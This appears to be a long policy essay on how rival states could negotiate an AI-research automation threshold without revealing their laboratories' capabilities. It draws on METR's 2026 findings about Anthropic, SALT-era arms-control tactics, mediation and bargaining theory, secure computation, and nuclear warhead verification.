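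The summary still changed people's minds. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concluded that full automation of AI research was nearer than he had thought. He also used the published findings to narrow down a question Anthropic had partly redacted, whether shortages of computing power would hold the research back. Progress had doubled without any faster growth in training compute, which counts against the most extreme view, that extra research labour barely helps unless compute grows faster too. A shortage could still take hold at several times today's pace, and Anthropic redacted the analysis that might have helped assess that possibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, made a bolder extrapolation, that fully recursive self-improvement might be less than a year away.

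METR's chart revealed information even about unreleased models, which it included under anonymous labels such as "Model 2" and "Model 3 Early". dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, noticed that these two had the same dates as public models and took them to be other versions built on the same pretraining. They differed from the public versions by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent pace of 29 points a year. dprkay assumed that "Model 4" belonged to Anthropic's Mythos line because of its timing and high score. No one outside the company can check these guesses, but an intelligence service would have made the same ones and had more information to compare them against.

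### "Below 2" in public

In an August risk report, Anthropic had said that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI (Benzinga, 14 August 2026). It had also become less confident in that judgement, because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate and no longer measured improvement.

Three months later METR estimated "about twice". It is tempting to conclude that Anthropic had understated its speed, but the two figures measure different things. Anthropic compared its research with the same research done without AI, while METR compared recent progress with progress in an earlier period. Suppose the pace has risen from 1 to 2, and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase. Without AI the pace would be 1.2, so AI makes progress

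2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7

times as fast as it would otherwise be. Both statements could therefore be true. On the same assumptions, METR's factor would have to reach about 2.7 before AI alone had doubled the pace. That is towards the upper end of what METR considered possible, but still within it.

The dates differ as well, since Anthropic was describing the summer and METR's data ran into October.

METR also reviewed the relevant part of the August report, after Anthropic gave it a private version and a lot of other unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

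So people who had seen the private version were less confident that Anthropic had not crossed its own threshold than the company was in its public statement. This is weak evidence of concealment. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it too. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought the August report disclosed a lot that the company could have kept to itself, some of it alarming. More likely, a company close to a threshold can't tell exactly when it crosses it, and careful insiders and outsiders can disagree about it in good faith.

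METR had been harsher about Anthropic's previous report, from February. In May, METR (2026) judged that it didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks from automated research. The report had relied in part on a survey of how staff used the models, and METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much. A treaty that let each side assess itself would face the same difficulty, and the reviewers would be less friendly.

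Anthropic had also published a number that let outsiders attempt the calculation without any access. *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were each producing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, though Anthropic warned that this almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity. In July, METR researcher Kwa (2026) nonetheless used the figure in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* to argue that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone had more than doubled what an individual researcher could do. Faster researchers don't speed up the company's progress by the same amount, because experiments still wait for chips. But when Anthropic stated in August that its research wasn't twice as fast, readers of Kwa's note already had reason to think it was getting close to that speed.

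### Why companies are imperfect stand-ins for states

OpenAI and Anthropic were much more open than the American and Soviet delegations were in the 1970s, but expecting the same of governments would be a mistake.

A company often gains by looking advanced, because it is trying to attract customers and staff, and a reputation for candour about risks may help it with regulators. A state may prefer to look slow if it fears sabotage or fears that its rival will speed up. Companies also risk less by disclosing information. The worst a competitor can do with OpenAI's loss curve is work harder or copy something, and Anthropic gave a similar competitive concern as the reason for its redactions. A rival state could use another state's disclosures to decide which data centre to attack.

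METR's access depended on conditions that rival governments would struggle to reproduce. Anthropic could choose an evaluator it trusted and redact whatever it wanted before publication. Two hostile governments would have to find an outside evaluator they both trusted, and neither would willingly let the other decide what to redact.

The number Pachocki published came from his own company's measurements, but a minister may have no such number. A state's proposal should therefore be weaker evidence about its laboratories than a company's proposal is about the company.

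Neither company was really bargaining. OpenAI's proposal didn't name a limit, so nobody could accept it and hold the company to one. The episode is good evidence of what developers will disclose when they want to start a discussion, but much weaker evidence of what they would reveal unintentionally while negotiating a binding limit.

The disclosures may matter more to states as information than as an analogy, because Beijing can read them. Suppose American delegates were told never to discuss their laboratories, and then refused a threshold of 3 measured against 2024 and 2025 during talks. The Chinese side would already know that METR had put Anthropic at about 2 in October and had not ruled out 3. It would learn little about Anthropic from the refusal, but might wonder about the American companies that had published less.

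## Which negotiating tactics limit what the talks reveal?

Governments cannot withdraw what METR and the AI companies published in 2026, but their delegations can still choose how to bargain. Directly countering a proposed trigger of 3 with a 6 is probably one of the most revealing ways to bargain. Diplomats found less revealing tactics during the nuclear talks of the 1970s, and people who work on AI governance have suggested others that no two governments have tried in negotiating an automation trigger. Most of these tactics slow the talks, and some make the treaty worse.

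### Starting from somebody else's draft

When A proposes 3, B wonders why A chose it. B would have less to wonder about if the number came from a stranger.

Two delegations can't create doubt between themselves about who proposed a number. In SALT II, which ran from 1972 to 1979, a joint group drafted the treaty and put disputed wording in square brackets. If the United States wanted a limit of 500 bombers and the Soviet Union wanted 600, the draft included both figures, with a 1 for the American figure and a 2 for the Soviet one, according to *Ambassador Ralph Earle, II* (Earle, 1998), an oral history by the lawyer who ended up leading the American side. Even without those labels, each delegation would have known who proposed each figure, because it knew which one it hadn't written. Delegations can hide who proposed a number only if it comes from someone outside the talks.

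A state could reveal less by proposing wording that scientists have already published. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together Chinese and Western researchers, who met in Beijing in March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself, including by building new systems of similar or greater ability, unless people explicitly approve and help. If one state proposed this wording, the other would learn little except that the first could accept it. No treaty contains the wording yet, so nobody knows how well it would hide a state's position in practice.

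Unfortunately, the scientists' statement doesn't include a speed-up factor, which the delegations need most, so negotiators would have to add one themselves. The scientists ask governments to register training runs above "certain compute or capability thresholds" but don't specify the thresholds, and they leave the methods for testing their red lines to later work.

Borrowed wording also stops hiding B's capabilities once B asks to change it. Suppose B accepts the sentence about self-improvement but asks to delete the mention of human help, leaving only the mention of human approval. A could guess that B's laboratories already have AI systems that build their successors with human approval but no human help.

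American and Chinese experts convened by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have worked on a shared glossary of AI terms, which is a less sensitive task. An expert who argues about the meaning of "training" in a glossary isn't asking for an exemption, so the argument reveals less than it would in treaty talks. That protection may end once a definition decides when duties begin. A government that was happy with the glossary may then want to renegotiate it, and its rival will ask why it wants the change.

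Unofficial dialogues can also test a threshold that no government wants to be identified with. On 4 December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries, including staff from national AI safety institutes and leading AI companies, met in London to discuss which AI risks governments should prohibit. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people use what they hear but not say who said it. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* reports the ideas that drew notable support, without attributing them to anyone. These included a ban on models that update their own weights in real time, and triggers for stricter rules at levels "yet to be defined".

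An official could have suggested 3 in such a meeting as a personal opinion and disowned it the next day. But that means A can't rely on anything it hears there. The rule also protects speakers only from people who weren't in the room, so if A's expert hears B's expert suggest 6, A knows who suggested it.

Informal talks caused the same trouble during SALT. William Van Cleave, who had advised the American delegation for the Pentagon and thought the resulting agreements were a bad deal, warned in July 1972 testimony that private conversations could give away American fallback positions, perhaps before Washington had settled on them (U.S. Senate, *International Negotiation*, 1973). Veteran American negotiators also considered informal encounters useful for finding out what the Soviets were prepared to give, according to The Christian Science Monitor's 1985 article *The Soviet style of negotiation*.

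AI companies are a third source of borrowed numbers. OpenAI's safety framework has a threshold at five times the pace of progress in 2024. Anthropic once set one at two years' worth of progress in a single year, measured against the average pace from early 2018 to early 2024. The London participants wanted regulators to check whether companies keep to such limits. Two governments could go further and use the limits as a first draft of their own trigger, though none have done so.

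Karnofsky noted that companies had published their thresholds with little explanation of how they chose them. That is a defect in a safety policy, but it would help here, because a rival can't tell which internal figure, if any, lies behind the 5. But everybody knows that OpenAI wrote it, so if the United States proposed 5 rather than 2, Chinese analysts would ask whether the company had lobbied for it. Beijing might also object to starting from an American company's text.

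A public benchmark written by academics is more neutral, but anyone can look up how released models score on it, which makes a refusal easier to interpret. If B's best public model scores 60 and B refuses a threshold of 80, A may suspect that B has an unreleased model close to 80.

### Making an answer harder to interpret

A delegation can hide which threshold it prefers by offering several at once. The United States did something like this in the spring of 1970, when it offered the Soviets two alternative packages. One included limits on MIRVs. The other set equal totals for missiles on land and at sea, with fewer fixed launchers on land.

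Offering a menu of options mainly protects the side that writes it. Suppose A offers B thresholds of 3, 5 and 8, each with different duties. B can't tell which one A wants, but it learns that A would accept 8, which an offer of 3 alone would have hidden. B can reveal more by choosing from the menu than by answering a single offer, because a choice among three options can carry up to 1.6 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for a yes or no.

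The Soviets declined to pick. Van Cleave told the U.S. Senate that they kept repeating general principles and avoided specifics, especially numbers. Within about two months there was pressure in Washington for a new offer, so the Soviets saw how flexible the Americans were while revealing very little themselves. Van Cleave thought this was a deliberate strategy, but the delegation may also have had no numbers to offer. Either way, the habit seems to have lasted. The American veterans of 1985 still described the Soviets as waiting for the United States to take the initiative, a tactic with the drawback that the other side writes the first draft.

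Negotiating the threshold together with unrelated issues hides more about a state's capabilities. In the first example of a refusal, A's estimate of the probability that B was near the threshold went from 30% to either 60% or 14%, depending on B's answer.

Suppose the offer also relaxes export controls on chips, which makes states near the threshold more likely to accept, and requires inspections of military data centres, which makes other states more likely to refuse. A state near the threshold might now refuse 50% of the time instead of 70%, and any other state 40% instead of 20%. A refusal would then raise A's estimate of the probability that B is near the threshold only to 35%, and an acceptance would lower it only to 26%. A learns almost nothing, because B may be responding to the chip or inspection terms.

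States often trade packages, but a package gives each side more reasons to say no and can be too complicated to negotiate. Van Cleave described American packages so intricate that changing one major part undid the rest. American and Chinese officials kept chip controls out of their AI discussion in September 2026, and putting them back in might end it.

A rival can also split a package. In August 1970 the United States offered to limit offensive missiles and missile defences together, with each country's defences either banned or restricted to its capital. The Soviets rejected the package and at the next session proposed a treaty that accepted the capital-only limit on defences but left offensive missiles free to increase. B could similarly welcome A's offer on chips and suggest a separate agreement about them. The package would then no longer hide either side's priorities, since A would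 have to explain how much the threshold mattered to it, and B would have shown which half it wanted.

A simpler tactic is to round the proposed thresholds. If both delegations may propose only 2, 5 or 10, a proposal of 5 could reflect a preference for 3.8 or 6.1. The drawback is that the resulting threshold suits neither side very well. Wide bands hide exact preferences in the same way.

A round number can still reveal a secret if a negotiator explains too much about it. In June 1979 Leonid Brezhnev handed President Carter a written statement promising not to increase production of the Soviet Backfire bomber above its present rate. Brezhnev also confirmed that the rate wouldn't exceed 30 a year, according to the SALT II documents on the Federation of American Scientists' site (1979). The limit of 30 alone would not have shown how far below it actual production was. Combined with the promise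 of no increase, it suggested that the Soviets were already building about 30 a year.

### Agreeing on the words before the number

In the summer of 1974, American and Soviet delegations took about three weeks to write a treaty banning nuclear tests above a certain size, before their countries had decided the size. A Soviet participant recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that they had the whole text printed on special treaty paper with a gap for the threshold. The two countries' leaders then chose 150 kilotons.

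Leaving the threshold blank makes it harder to infer a state's position from its arguments over wording. If B asks for a change to the definition of software progress before the threshold is filled in, A can't conclude that the change would keep B's speed-up factor below 3. The delegates also can't reveal a number they haven't been given. But B's experts will still ask for wording that suits their laboratories, so the blank protects the speed-up factor better than it protects research methods.

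The drawback is that a definition may suit one threshold and not another. A method as imprecise as METR's at Anthropic might work for a threshold of 10 but would be almost useless for a threshold of 3, and the drafters wouldn't know which threshold they were writing for. Measurement problems also helped delay the 1974 treaty, which didn't formally come into force until 1990, partly because the United States wanted better ways to check the size of Soviet tests.

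States can hide more by agreeing on rules for a period that is some way off. President Gerald Ford and Brezhnev did this at Vladivostok in November 1974. The joint statement in the Ford Library covers October 1977 to the end of 1985 and gives both sides the right to "a certain agreed aggregate number" of missiles and bombers, but doesn't include the number. The leaders had settled on 2,400 for each side, of which 1,320 could have multiple warheads, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

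Because the limits were equal and wouldn't apply for three years, neither country had to ask for a figure that matched its existing forces. This concealed little, however, because missiles take years to build and each government had a good idea of what it would own in 1977. AI laboratories can't predict their capabilities nearly that far ahead. A minister who agrees today to a threshold for 2029 reveals very little about today's laboratories and may not know whether the threshold will help or hurt. But by 2029 the treaty could be too late to matter. A delay of six months would be safer for the world but would reveal more about current capabilities.

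The side that a negotiating principle favors can change. When SALT began in late 1969, the United States had about 1,700 long-range missile launchers and the Soviets had 1,200 to 1,300, by Van Cleave's figures. A freeze at existing levels would have preserved an American lead. By May 1971 the Soviets had about 2,000, so the same principle would have preserved a Soviet lead. A state that knows it is speeding up can foresee such a reversal. If B suddenly starts to favor letting each side keep whatever it has on the day a treaty starts, A has a clue about B's trend.

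Principles can also be so vague that they settle nothing. The Soviets spent years talking about "equality and equal security", and Earle said nobody on the American side ever knew what it meant. Before Vladivostok, the SALT II talks went on for two years without any treaty language under discussion, and Earle admitted he didn't really know what the delegations had done in that time.

### Keeping the delegation in the dark

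Delegates can't reveal what they don't know, and the Soviet military applied this principle even to senior civilians in the Soviet delegation to SALT. At one session its head, Vladimir Semenov, who had been a deputy foreign minister for a decade, confused the American Minuteman missile with the much larger Soviet SS-9. Colonel-General Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior Soviet officer present, interrupted to correct him. According to *Cold Dawn and the Mind of Kissinger* (Allison, 1974), Ogarkov then urged an American delegate to stop talking so specifically about Soviet hardware, because such matters "need not concern our civilian colleagues".

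Other Soviet diplomats were also told little. At a conference whose transcript the National Security Archive published, the former Soviet ambassador in Washington recalled being instructed to tell the Americans Moscow's position and not to compromise, without being told what Moscow really wanted. Soviet diplomats didn't know the Soviet names for their own weapons and used the Western ones.

For most of the talks, the Americans supplied the figures for Soviet forces, and the delegations bargained largely over these estimates. The Soviets were protected because they could discuss the estimates without confirming them, but every estimate showed them what the Americans could count by satellite. Mistakes could also go uncorrected, as when the American list of test ranges left out Kamchatka.

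This practice would be hard to repeat with AI research, which satellites can't observe. A could open by saying it believes B is at 4, and B's delegates could bargain from that figure without commenting on it. But A's estimate might be wrong by a factor of two, which would show B how little A knew.

The Soviets eventually had to agree to figures in SALT II, which included a joint statement of both sides' forces as of 1 November 1978. The table adds up the main categories and compares them with the Vladivostok limits.

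| | United States | Soviet Union | Vladivostok limit for each side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based intercontinental missile launchers | 1,054 | 1,398 | |
| Submarine missile launchers | 656 | 950 | |
| Heavy bombers | 574 | 156 | |
| Total | 2,284 | 2,504 | 2,400 |
| Missile launchers with multiple warheads | 1,046 | 704 | 1,320 |

Satellites could already count most of these. An AI treaty could similarly have both sides declare how many chips or data centres they own but not their research speed, although that wouldn't help anyone apply a speed-up threshold.

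Repeated declarations reveal a trend. Each side also declared its forces on the day it signed the treaty, 18 June 1979. The Soviet total for land-based launchers with multiple warheads had risen from 576 to 608 in seven and a half months, or about 50 a year. If B declared a factor of 2.0 in January and 2.6 in July, A would learn both the current factor and how fast it was rising, and the rate might matter more.

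Governments also control what delegates say. As head of the American delegation, Earle required its members to clear meetings with the Soviets in advance, because newcomers had unknowingly told the Soviets things they shouldn't have. The Soviets were stricter. When the Americans started asking questions after the formal statements, Viktor Karpov, Semenov's deputy, begged Earle to stop improvising because it made Semenov nervous.

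Both sides were also very slow to reply, sometimes taking several months to answer a proposal on cruise missiles. One advantage was that, because every pause was long, neither side could learn anything from the other's pauses. In the opening dispute, B's recess before proposing 6 gave A reason to wonder what had happened during it. If both sides had to wait two weeks before answering anything, A could infer nothing from the delay.

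As a result, the Soviet delegates often couldn't negotiate. Semenov worked from a thick stack of notes. When Earle once told him that the United States accepted the Soviet wording of a paragraph, Semenov still found the right note and read out the arguments for accepting that wording. The Americans also proposed a special panel on definitions, but the proposal failed because the Soviets didn't want to take part.

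American delegates had the same problem on a smaller scale, because Henry Kissinger held private talks with Soviet leaders and told the delegation little about them. Earle estimated that Kissinger's aide told the head of the delegation about 60% of what happened, and that the head passed on about 60% of that, which left Earle with about 36%. The Soviets sometimes proposed something Kissinger had already accepted, and the American delegation criticised it.

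A delegate's ignorance would be more dangerous in talks about research automation, because so much depends on a definition. Suppose B's delegate agrees to exempt code that AI writes and a person reviews, without knowing that AI now does the reviewing at B's best laboratory. The exemption would not cover that laboratory's code, so the duties may begin much earlier than B's ministers expected. A delegate who knew how the laboratory worked would have objected, and A would have learned from the objection that AI was doing the reviewing.

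Keeping civilian negotiators uninformed also revealed information, because Ogarkov's interruption showed the Americans who on the Soviet side knew what. By 1985 Soviet civilian negotiators were much better informed about American weapons and had more control over the talks than the military, according to The Christian Science Monitor, although the American delegation still tended to know more about both arsenals. The Soviets may have decided that keeping their civilians uninformed did them too much harm.

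A government also can't easily control an adviser with other loyalties. By Earle's account, the American military's representative, General Edward Rowny, reported throughout the talks to an aide of Senator Henry Jackson, a leading critic of arms control. A delegation on AI would probably need engineers from the companies it meant to regulate, and they could report to their employers in the same way.

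### The dispute over 3 and 6, with precautions

Suppose A and B start again. The duties will bind only a state whose own laboratories reach the threshold. This time the delegations use several of these tactics together:

1. They begin with a text by outside scientists that defines the speed-up factor, uses 2024 as the baseline and leaves the threshold blank.
2. Technical experts settle the wording without knowing which thresholds their governments are considering. Each side must request exactly five changes, whether or not it needs five.
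3. Political delegates compare three packages, with thresholds of 2, 4 and 8. Each has different terms on chip sales and inspections. The delegates say which packages their governments could accept.
4. Every reply takes two weeks.

A can accept the packages with 2 and 4, and B can accept those with 4 and 8. They settle on 4 without anyone mentioning 3 or 6.

Suppose A began by thinking B's laboratories were equally likely to be in any of four bands. The refusal rates are the same as above, and the higher rate applies to thresholds that B's laboratories have already reached. The table shows A's estimates after B has refused a threshold of 2 and accepted thresholds of 4 and 8, assuming the three answers are independent.

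| B's speed-up factor | Before the talks | After answers about bare thresholds | After answers about packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | 25% | 16% | 24% |
| 2 to 4 | 25% | 56% | 30% |
| 4 to 8 | 25% | 21% | 25% |
| Above 8 | 25% | 8% | 21% |

The packages hide nearly everything in this example only because B cares about chips and inspections. If A knew that B's government cared about neither, A could ignore both and use the middle column.

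B's requests for changes to the text reveal more. Suppose A thinks there is a 30% chance that B's laboratories let AI agents design and run experiments overnight, and B asks to exempt such experiments. If 60% of states that run them would ask, and 10% of states that don't, A's estimate rises to 72%. The rule about five changes helps, because a state with only two real requests has to invent three more. If that raises the share of states asking without running such experiments from 10% to 30%, A's estimate rises only to 46%, though this is still a bigger change than any the packages caused.

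B has learned less about A than it did the first time. B could infer from A's original figure of 3 that A's own laboratories were well short of it, and perhaps that A's spies thought B was close to it. Now B knows only that A rejected the package with 8, which any government worried about automation might do. B could still learn from A's five changes. If one replaces quarterly measurements with monthly ones, B may guess that A thinks B is speeding up quickly.

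Each side also knows that the other was willing to sign at 4. A state that signs probably doesn't expect to reach 4 within weeks, unless it plans to cheat or badly wants the chips. No procedure that ends in a known threshold can hide this. But a mediator could have collected the delegates' answers about 2 and 8 in confidence.

A gives up more than B for the secrecy, since it wanted a threshold of 3 and got 4. The procedure also takes time. Eight exchanges at two weeks each would take almost four months. In the earlier example of a bluff, B's laboratories were at 2.5 and gained a point every six months. By the end of the talks they would be at about 3.1, past the threshold that A first proposed.

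All these precautions depend on every delegate being discreet. If one of B's delegates asks over lunch whether the trigger could be raised from 4 to 4.5, A will suspect that somebody in B's capital has seen a figure close to 4.

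## Can a neutral party or cryptography fix a threshold without exposing either side?

In the repeated talks, each delegation still saw which packages the other could accept. A mediator could hear each side's answers in private and announce only one proposal. Suppose A tells the mediator it can accept any threshold from 2 to 5, B says 4 to 9, and the mediator proposes 4.5. If both sign, neither has seen the other refuse anything.

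### What a mediator adds

Confidentiality can also make a deal more likely. In *Mediation and Peace*, Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) model two states that must divide a prize or fight over it. Each is either strong or weak, and only the state itself knows which. Suppose each state is equally likely to be strong or weak, the prize is worth 100, and a fight destroys 20 of it. If a strong state fights a weak one, the strong state gets 64 and the weak one gets 16. Evenly matched states get 40 each.

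With these invented numbers, their formulas give the best strategy for a mediator who hears both states privately:

- **Both weak:** propose 50 each.
- **One strong, one weak:** propose 64 for the strong state about 69% of the time, and 50 each otherwise.
- **Both strong:** propose 50 each about 43% of the time. Otherwise walk away, which leads to a fight.

A strong state that is offered 50 can't tell whether its rival is weak. The rival has a 42% chance of being weak, so fighting would also bring the strong state 50 on average, and it has no reason to refuse the offer. Overall, the states fight 14% of the time.

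If the two states told each other their strength directly, a strong state would know when its rival was weak and would always insist on 64. Weak states would then gain more by posing as strong, so talks between two states that both claimed to be strong would have to fail more often to deter bluffing. With a single honest exchange of statements, the two states would fight at least 21% of the time.

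This advantage depends on the kind of secret each side holds. Hörner and colleagues assume that each state's secret affects how its rival would fare in a fight. Fey and Ramsay, two political scientists they cite, found no advantage for a go-between when each side's secret was only its own cost of fighting. Talks about a trigger involve both kinds of secret. B's dislike of inspections matters mainly to B, but the speed of B's laboratories also affects how A would do in a race.

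The mediator must also be willing to walk away from two strong states that would both have accepted 50. An official who has spent a year on a treaty may find that very hard. Hörner and colleagues concede that if mediators can't commit to quitting, mediation may be no better than direct talks.

A mediator who knows both states' limits is an obvious target for spies, and a single theft could reveal more than months of bargaining. B must also trust the mediator not to favour A or pass on what it hears. A third country acting as mediator could itself benefit from knowing both limits if it has its own AI laboratories.

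### Comparing limits without showing them

Secure computation lets the two states do the mediator's calculation without anyone learning both limits. *Protocols for Secure Computations* (Yao, 1982) introduced the subject with two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their wealth. If both states' limits are whole numbers from 1 to 10, the same method can show whether A's maximum of 5 is at least as high as B's minimum of 4.

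1. B picks a large random number and encrypts it with A's public key. Anyone can use this key to encrypt a number, but only A can decrypt the result.
2. B subtracts 3, which is one less than its minimum, and sends A the answer.
3. A decrypts that number and the nine numbers that follow it. The fourth result is B's random number, but all ten look random to A.
4. A divides each result by the same prime number and keeps only the remainders. It leaves the first five alone, because its maximum is 5, and adds 1 to the rest. A then sends B the list and the prime.
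5. B checks the fourth entry against the remainder of its own random number. They match, so A's maximum is at least 4. B tells A that the ranges overlap.

A has seen nothing that identifies the 4. B can't tell which of the other entries A changed, because it doesn't know what they were before. If A had sent the full numbers instead of remainders, B could have found out by encrypting them again. Yao also proved that two parties can compute any function of their private numbers in this way, with each learning only what follows from its own number and the result.

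That last condition matters a great deal. Suppose A and B enter their full ranges, 2 to 5 and 4 to 9, and the protocol returns the midpoint of the overlap, 4.5. A knows the overlap can't go above its own maximum of 5, so a midpoint of 4.5 means the overlap can't start below 4. Since A would have accepted 2, it can infer that B's minimum is at least 4. B can likewise infer from its own minimum of 4 that A's maximum is at most 5.

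The leak is worse if A already knows that B would accept a threshold of 5 or higher, perhaps because B once proposed 6. The overlap must then end at 5, so A can work out that B's minimum is exactly 4. A learns this number, the one B most wanted to hide, even though the encryption worked perfectly.

The states could choose a less revealing output. The protocol could draw a threshold at random from the overlap, or an outsider could propose one and the protocol could report only whether both states accept it. The table shows what A would conclude in each case if it initially thought B's minimum was equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 8, and knew that B would accept anything from that minimum up to 9.

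| B's minimum | Before | Midpoint is 4.5 | Random draw is 4.5 | Both accept an outside proposal of 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 25% | 0% | 31% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0% | 23% | 25% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 100% | 46% | 25% |
| 5 to 8 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The draw is still evidence for 4, because a draw is more likely to land near 4.5 when the overlap is narrow. The states must also agree to draw only once, since repeated draws would gradually show where the overlap begins and ends.

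Announcing only a yes or no reveals the least. If A secretly rejects the outside proposal, the result is "no" whatever B said, and A learns nothing about B. But if A accepts and the result is "no", A knows that B refused. A string of such proposals would narrow B's range just as offers of 2, 4 and 8 did. An outside proposal can also fail even though the ranges overlap, as a proposal of 3 would here, while a random draw would always produce a threshold that both states had said they could accept.

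Yao also imagined an "oblivious negotiation", in which a buyer and seller would each enter a complete bargaining strategy and the protocol would work out how the negotiation would have ended, without revealing either side's tactics to the other. In principle, A and B could enter their plans for the whole treaty, but each would have to specify in advance how it would respond to everything the other might do.

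### Why the states may still lie

Yao's methods can catch a party that departs from the agreed steps, but he pointed out that no protocol can stop someone from acting as though they had a different number. The midpoint rule gives each side a reason to do this. If A says its maximum is 4.4 instead of 5, the result falls from 4.5 to 4.2. If B says its minimum is 4.6 instead of 4, the result rises from 4.5 to 4.8. If both do it, the protocol finds no overlap, and they lose a deal that both wanted.

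A state no longer has this temptation if it can only answer yes or no to an outside proposal and no second proposal will follow. Its answer can't change the threshold on offer, so it does best to accept if it prefers that threshold to no deal. But if either state rejects the proposal, they get no deal, even when both would have accepted a different threshold.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, showed that this choice between honesty and lost deals is hard to avoid. They considered a buyer and a seller with independent valuations of an object, each knowing only their own. In general, without an outside subsidy, no set of rules can give both sides a reason to be honest, keep both willing to take part and complete every sale where the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

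Suppose the object is worth 40 to the seller and 60 to the buyer. If the buyer pays 40 and the seller receives 60, regardless of the valuation each reports for themselves, neither has a reason to lie, but an outside subsidy has to cover the missing 20. Without it, the price must depend on what they report, so the buyer will understate his valuation and the seller will overstate hers. Myerson and Satterthwaite's result means that cleverer rules generally can't eliminate the shortfall.

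In talks about a trigger, B might in effect sell A an earlier start to the duties in exchange for chips. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* reviews ways around the theorem, but they don't help A and B much. One requires many buyers and sellers. Another can work when the expected gains are large and an uninformed third party is willing to cover the imbalance, but it is hard to think of a third party that could hand out enough chips to matter to two AI superpowers. The mediator in the earlier example had no subsidy, and it had to abandon some deals between strong states to get honest reports.

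Some inputs are harder to fake than others. An auditor might certify B's current speed-up factor before B enters it into a protocol, but nobody can audit the lowest threshold B's ministers would accept, because that is a preference. The closest precedent for certifying inputs is nuclear inspection, where inspectors had to check secret objects without seeing the measurements.

### A green light for plutonium

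From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on the Trilateral Initiative, a project to find a way to place plutonium from dismantled weapons under permanent monitoring. The plutonium's shape, mass and composition could reveal how the weapons worked. *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021) describes how the project reduced the inspection to three questions: whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether its mass exceeded a threshold set for that facility.

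Detectors would measure the gamma rays and neutrons coming from a closed container. An information barrier, which combines shielding, electronics and security procedures, would hide the readings and show the inspector only a green or red light for each question. The design was meant to ease the trade-off between transparency and security by letting the inspector check the plutonium without learning much that would help a rival.

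*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes the design. The computers had no hard drives and kept secret data only in memory that went blank without power, and a separate device cut the power if anyone opened the system during a secret measurement. Inspectors could see the full readings when the system measured unclassified plutonium. Because the security controls were separate from the measuring equipment, inspectors could expect the equipment to behave the same way when the readings were hidden.

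AI negotiators can learn the most from how the thresholds were chosen. *Attributes and Thresholds in Measurements for Transparency Initiatives* (Johnson, 2000) explains how properties were chosen for a closely related American demonstration. Each property had to help distinguish weapons material from other material and be measurable with instruments. It also had to be "amenable to negotiation", because delegates can't discuss a property whose existence is secret. The measurement also had to collect as little other information as possible.

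Weapons-grade plutonium contains relatively little of the isotope plutonium-240. The American definition was public, but Russia considered its own sensitive, so the designers used neither definition and tested whether there was less than a tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239. Weapons-grade plutonium is at least 93% plutonium-239, according to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), so its ratio can't be much above 0.075. Plutonium from power reactors has a ratio of about 0.25. A threshold of 0.1 separated the two grades even if a reading was off by 10%, and Russia didn't have to disclose its definition.

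The mass threshold was harder to set. If the threshold is 3 kilograms, an inspector who sees a green light learns that the container holds more than 3 kilograms, so a threshold close to the true mass would reveal a design secret. But a very low threshold would let a state pass off a small amount of plutonium as a weapon component. When Langner and colleagues wrote, the three parties still hadn't set a figure and expected it to differ from one inventory to another.

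A speed-up factor is more like the mass than the isotope ratio. Negotiators could set a threshold for the ratio without revealing anyone's secret because there was a wide gap between the two kinds of plutonium. AI laboratories may pass through every value from 1 to 10 as they speed up, so any threshold the negotiators choose could be just above some laboratory's current speed.

The Trilateral Initiative also left open who should build the equipment. If the inspectors supplied it, the host would want to take it apart to check for hidden transmitters, and the inspectors would then wonder what the host had changed. If the host supplied it, the host might rig the green light. Mayhew reports that the three parties agreed to design, build and test it together, but the American and Russian governments ended the project before that could happen. Russian scientists later built a working system, called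 AVNG, with American money and demonstrated it in 2009, according to a bibliography of the same name (Smith and Macarthur, 2019). The IAEA never used it to monitor weapons plutonium.

### Comparing one warhead with another

Broad thresholds can let fakes through, so physicists have also tried comparing a warhead with one that inspectors already trust. Researchers at Princeton proposed doing this with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The warhead's owner secretly preloads sets of detectors with counts chosen so that measuring a genuine warhead would bring every detector to the same total. The inspector chooses at random which set to use with which warhead, so the owner can't prepare one set for a fake. If both warheads are genuine, the inspector sees only a uniform total and learns nothing about what is inside.

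Warhead verification is difficult because a fake can match a real warhead's shape but contain different material. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) warns of hoaxes that replace weapons-grade plutonium with depleted uranium or reactor-grade plutonium, which are easier to spare. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) showed experimentally that neutron beam measurements could be sensitive to both an object's isotopes and its geometry while physically encrypting the information.

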